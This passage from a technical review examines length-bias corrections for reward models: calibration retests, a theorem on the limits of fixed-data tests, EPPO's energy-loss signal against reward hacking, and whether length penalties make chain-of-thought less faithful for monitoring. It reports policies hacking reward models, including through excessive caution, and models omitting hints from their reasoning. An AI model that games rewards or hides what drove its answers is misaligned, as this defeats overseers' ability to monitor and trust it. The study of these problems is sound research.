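| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

Calibration overcorrected on the four newer models and left them preferring shorter answers. On 807 math problems from GSM8K, it instead left all five reward models preferring longer answers. Hard problems with long answers and low scores may explain the reversal, as they might in *CoLD*. The AllenAI model's accuracy dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other four changed by at most 0.6 points.

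On AlpacaEval, the probe brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models, and the answers it picked were better for four of them. For the AllenAI model, the answers were clearly worse even though the correlation was almost zero, so removing length bias within prompts evidently doesn't guarantee better answers.

These results support only a cautious comparison of the two fixes. The probe paper and the retest share three authors, and they ran calibration at one default strength. Most of the differences in win rate are small. The retest includes no tuned length penalty and does not measure confidence or sycophancy, so where answers got worse, it cannot show whether substitution or simple overcorrection was the cause.

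Calibration's failure within prompts may be easy to fix. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length before fitting the curve removes the differences between prompts. In the invented example, the fitted slope would then be zero and the correction would change nothing. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends this centering for linear corrections, but the retest doesn't include it for the calibration curve.

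### What tests on fixed data cannot certify

The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can guarantee that a correction works. The proof uses a reward made of three features in equal parts, which can be called length, confidence and true quality. In the test data, the features are unrelated, and the correction removes length exactly. The proof changes only the reference policy and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test data the same.

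| Length and confidence under the reference policy | Length and quality under the reference policy | Confidence after correction | Quality after correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Correlation −0.5 | No change | Rises | Success |
| Correlation 0.5 | Correlation −0.5 | Falls | Rises | Success with a side effect |
| Correlation 0.5 | Slight positive correlation | Falls | Falls | Bias substitution |
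| Unrelated | Correlation 0.5 | No change | Falls | Overcorrection |

All four cases give identical results on the test data, even if the tester knows the true quality of every test answer. The outcomes differ because the policy's own answers combine the features differently. The outcomes follow the covariance formula above, and in this linear model confidence would change by the same amount even if the reward ignored it.

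The definition of substitution also covers any change in another unwanted feature, including a decrease, so the third case qualifies even though confidence falls. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5 instead, confidence would rise, as it did in the GRPO experiment.

The result depends on the test answers coming from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If they come from the reference policy and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the optimal policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy often produces answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

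The theorem also shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are. Tests on fixed data can still be informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N performance and 0.61 with PPO performance.

A companion theorem shows that the outcome can be classified by measuring true quality and every unwanted feature besides length in the policies before and after the correction. This is true almost by definition, because the categories are defined by how those measurements change. But in practice, nobody can measure true quality directly or list every feature that matters.

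The researchers then applied this standard to 30 published works on reward bias, including ODIN, SimPO and FiMi-RM. None reported enough to show that its correction met the standard. Five showed a drop in quality in at least one setting, though for two of them the drop appeared only in the retest above. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure the other features, and thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

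In R-DPO, one of the five, the length term lowered the win rate on Reddit summaries from about 56% to 45% at a β of 0.05. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, but the survey estimates that it is significant. With 256 answers per policy, the gap is about two and a half standard errors, which supports the survey's estimate.

The proposed remedy is to run the corrected reward model in best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run and measure the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. The researchers recommend using at least two reference policies of different origins and reporting the spread of the rewards before and after the correction, since changing the rewards' scale acts like changing β.

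If quality falls, they also recommend testing the correction at several partial strengths. If a weaker correction improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing useful information. For a length penalty, this is the usual search over α. They could have used this test to answer the main question about their own GRPO experiment.

### Reward hacking that a length penalty leaves behind

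A length penalty can also fail to prevent other forms of reward hacking. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, trained four base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with PPO. Training was more stable with a length penalty than without one, but the win rate against the supervised model still fell late in training. They attribute the fall to patterns that length doesn't capture, such as excessive caution. Their only evidence of caution is examples, and they do not show that the penalized policy was more cautious than an unpenalized one, so the same hacking may also occur without the penalty.

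EPPO uses a signal from inside the policy, called energy loss. A layer's energy loss is the sum of the absolute values of its inputs minus the same sum for its outputs. The final layer's energy loss rose during PPO, and it rose most in answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. EPPO subtracts from the reward a multiple of the change in this loss relative to the supervised model.

The length penalty was one of the baselines. The table shows EPPO's win rate minus its loss rate against each opponent, as judged by GPT-4, so a smaller number means a stronger opponent.

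| Miao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Helpful dialogues | Harmless dialogues | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 |
| PPO with a length penalty | 60 | 34 | 42 | 24 |
| PPO with ODIN | 50 | 22 | 40 | 9 |

By this measure, the length penalty improved on ordinary PPO in all 16 combinations of base model and test set. The KL penalty did better than the length penalty in 11 of the 12 dialogue comparisons, but worse on summaries with all four base models. This is consistent with the length penalty fixing verbosity but not other problems in dialogue.

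ODIN came closer to EPPO than the length penalty did on all four test sets, though by only 2 points on AlpacaFarm. This is modest evidence that a dedicated fix works better than a simple length penalty, because the two were not compared directly and the win rates were not corrected for length. Miao and colleagues tested several strengths of the KL penalty to make it a fair baseline, and the length penalty's ranking is reliable only if it was tuned as carefully.

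### Shorter reasoning and faithfulness

Penalizing reasoning length might also lead a model to leave out what determined its answer, which would make its reasoning less useful for monitoring. A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors one option. When the model switches to the hinted option, its reasoning counts as faithful if it gives the hint as a reason.

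In 2026 experiments, faithfulness rose as the penalty got stronger. The models were Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, all trained on mathematics with a penalty that applied only to correct answers. Part of Qwen3-4B's rise would be expected, because its faithfulness already varied with reasoning length before training. But about 59% of the rise under the strongest penalty remained after accounting for the change in length, and the cause is unknown.

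Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite for the same kind of penalty. Their test searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so it also counted cases where the model mentioned the hint and then dismissed it. The newer test counted only reasoning that relied on the hint. Rerunning the older test largely reproduced the older results, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from the different definitions of faithfulness.

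These experiments rewarded correct mathematics, so there was no learned preference for confidence or caution to exploit, but the penalty still had side effects. When asked to count the spelling errors in a long text, Qwen3-4B was right 94% of the time before training and 84% afterwards. It sometimes made mistakes because it checked whole paragraphs at once instead of single words. On requests involving fraud and deception, all three models gave curt refusals more often and explained their refusals less often. On 100 ordinary chat prompts, a judge found similar rates of hallucination and confusion in Qwen3-4B's answers with and without the penalty.
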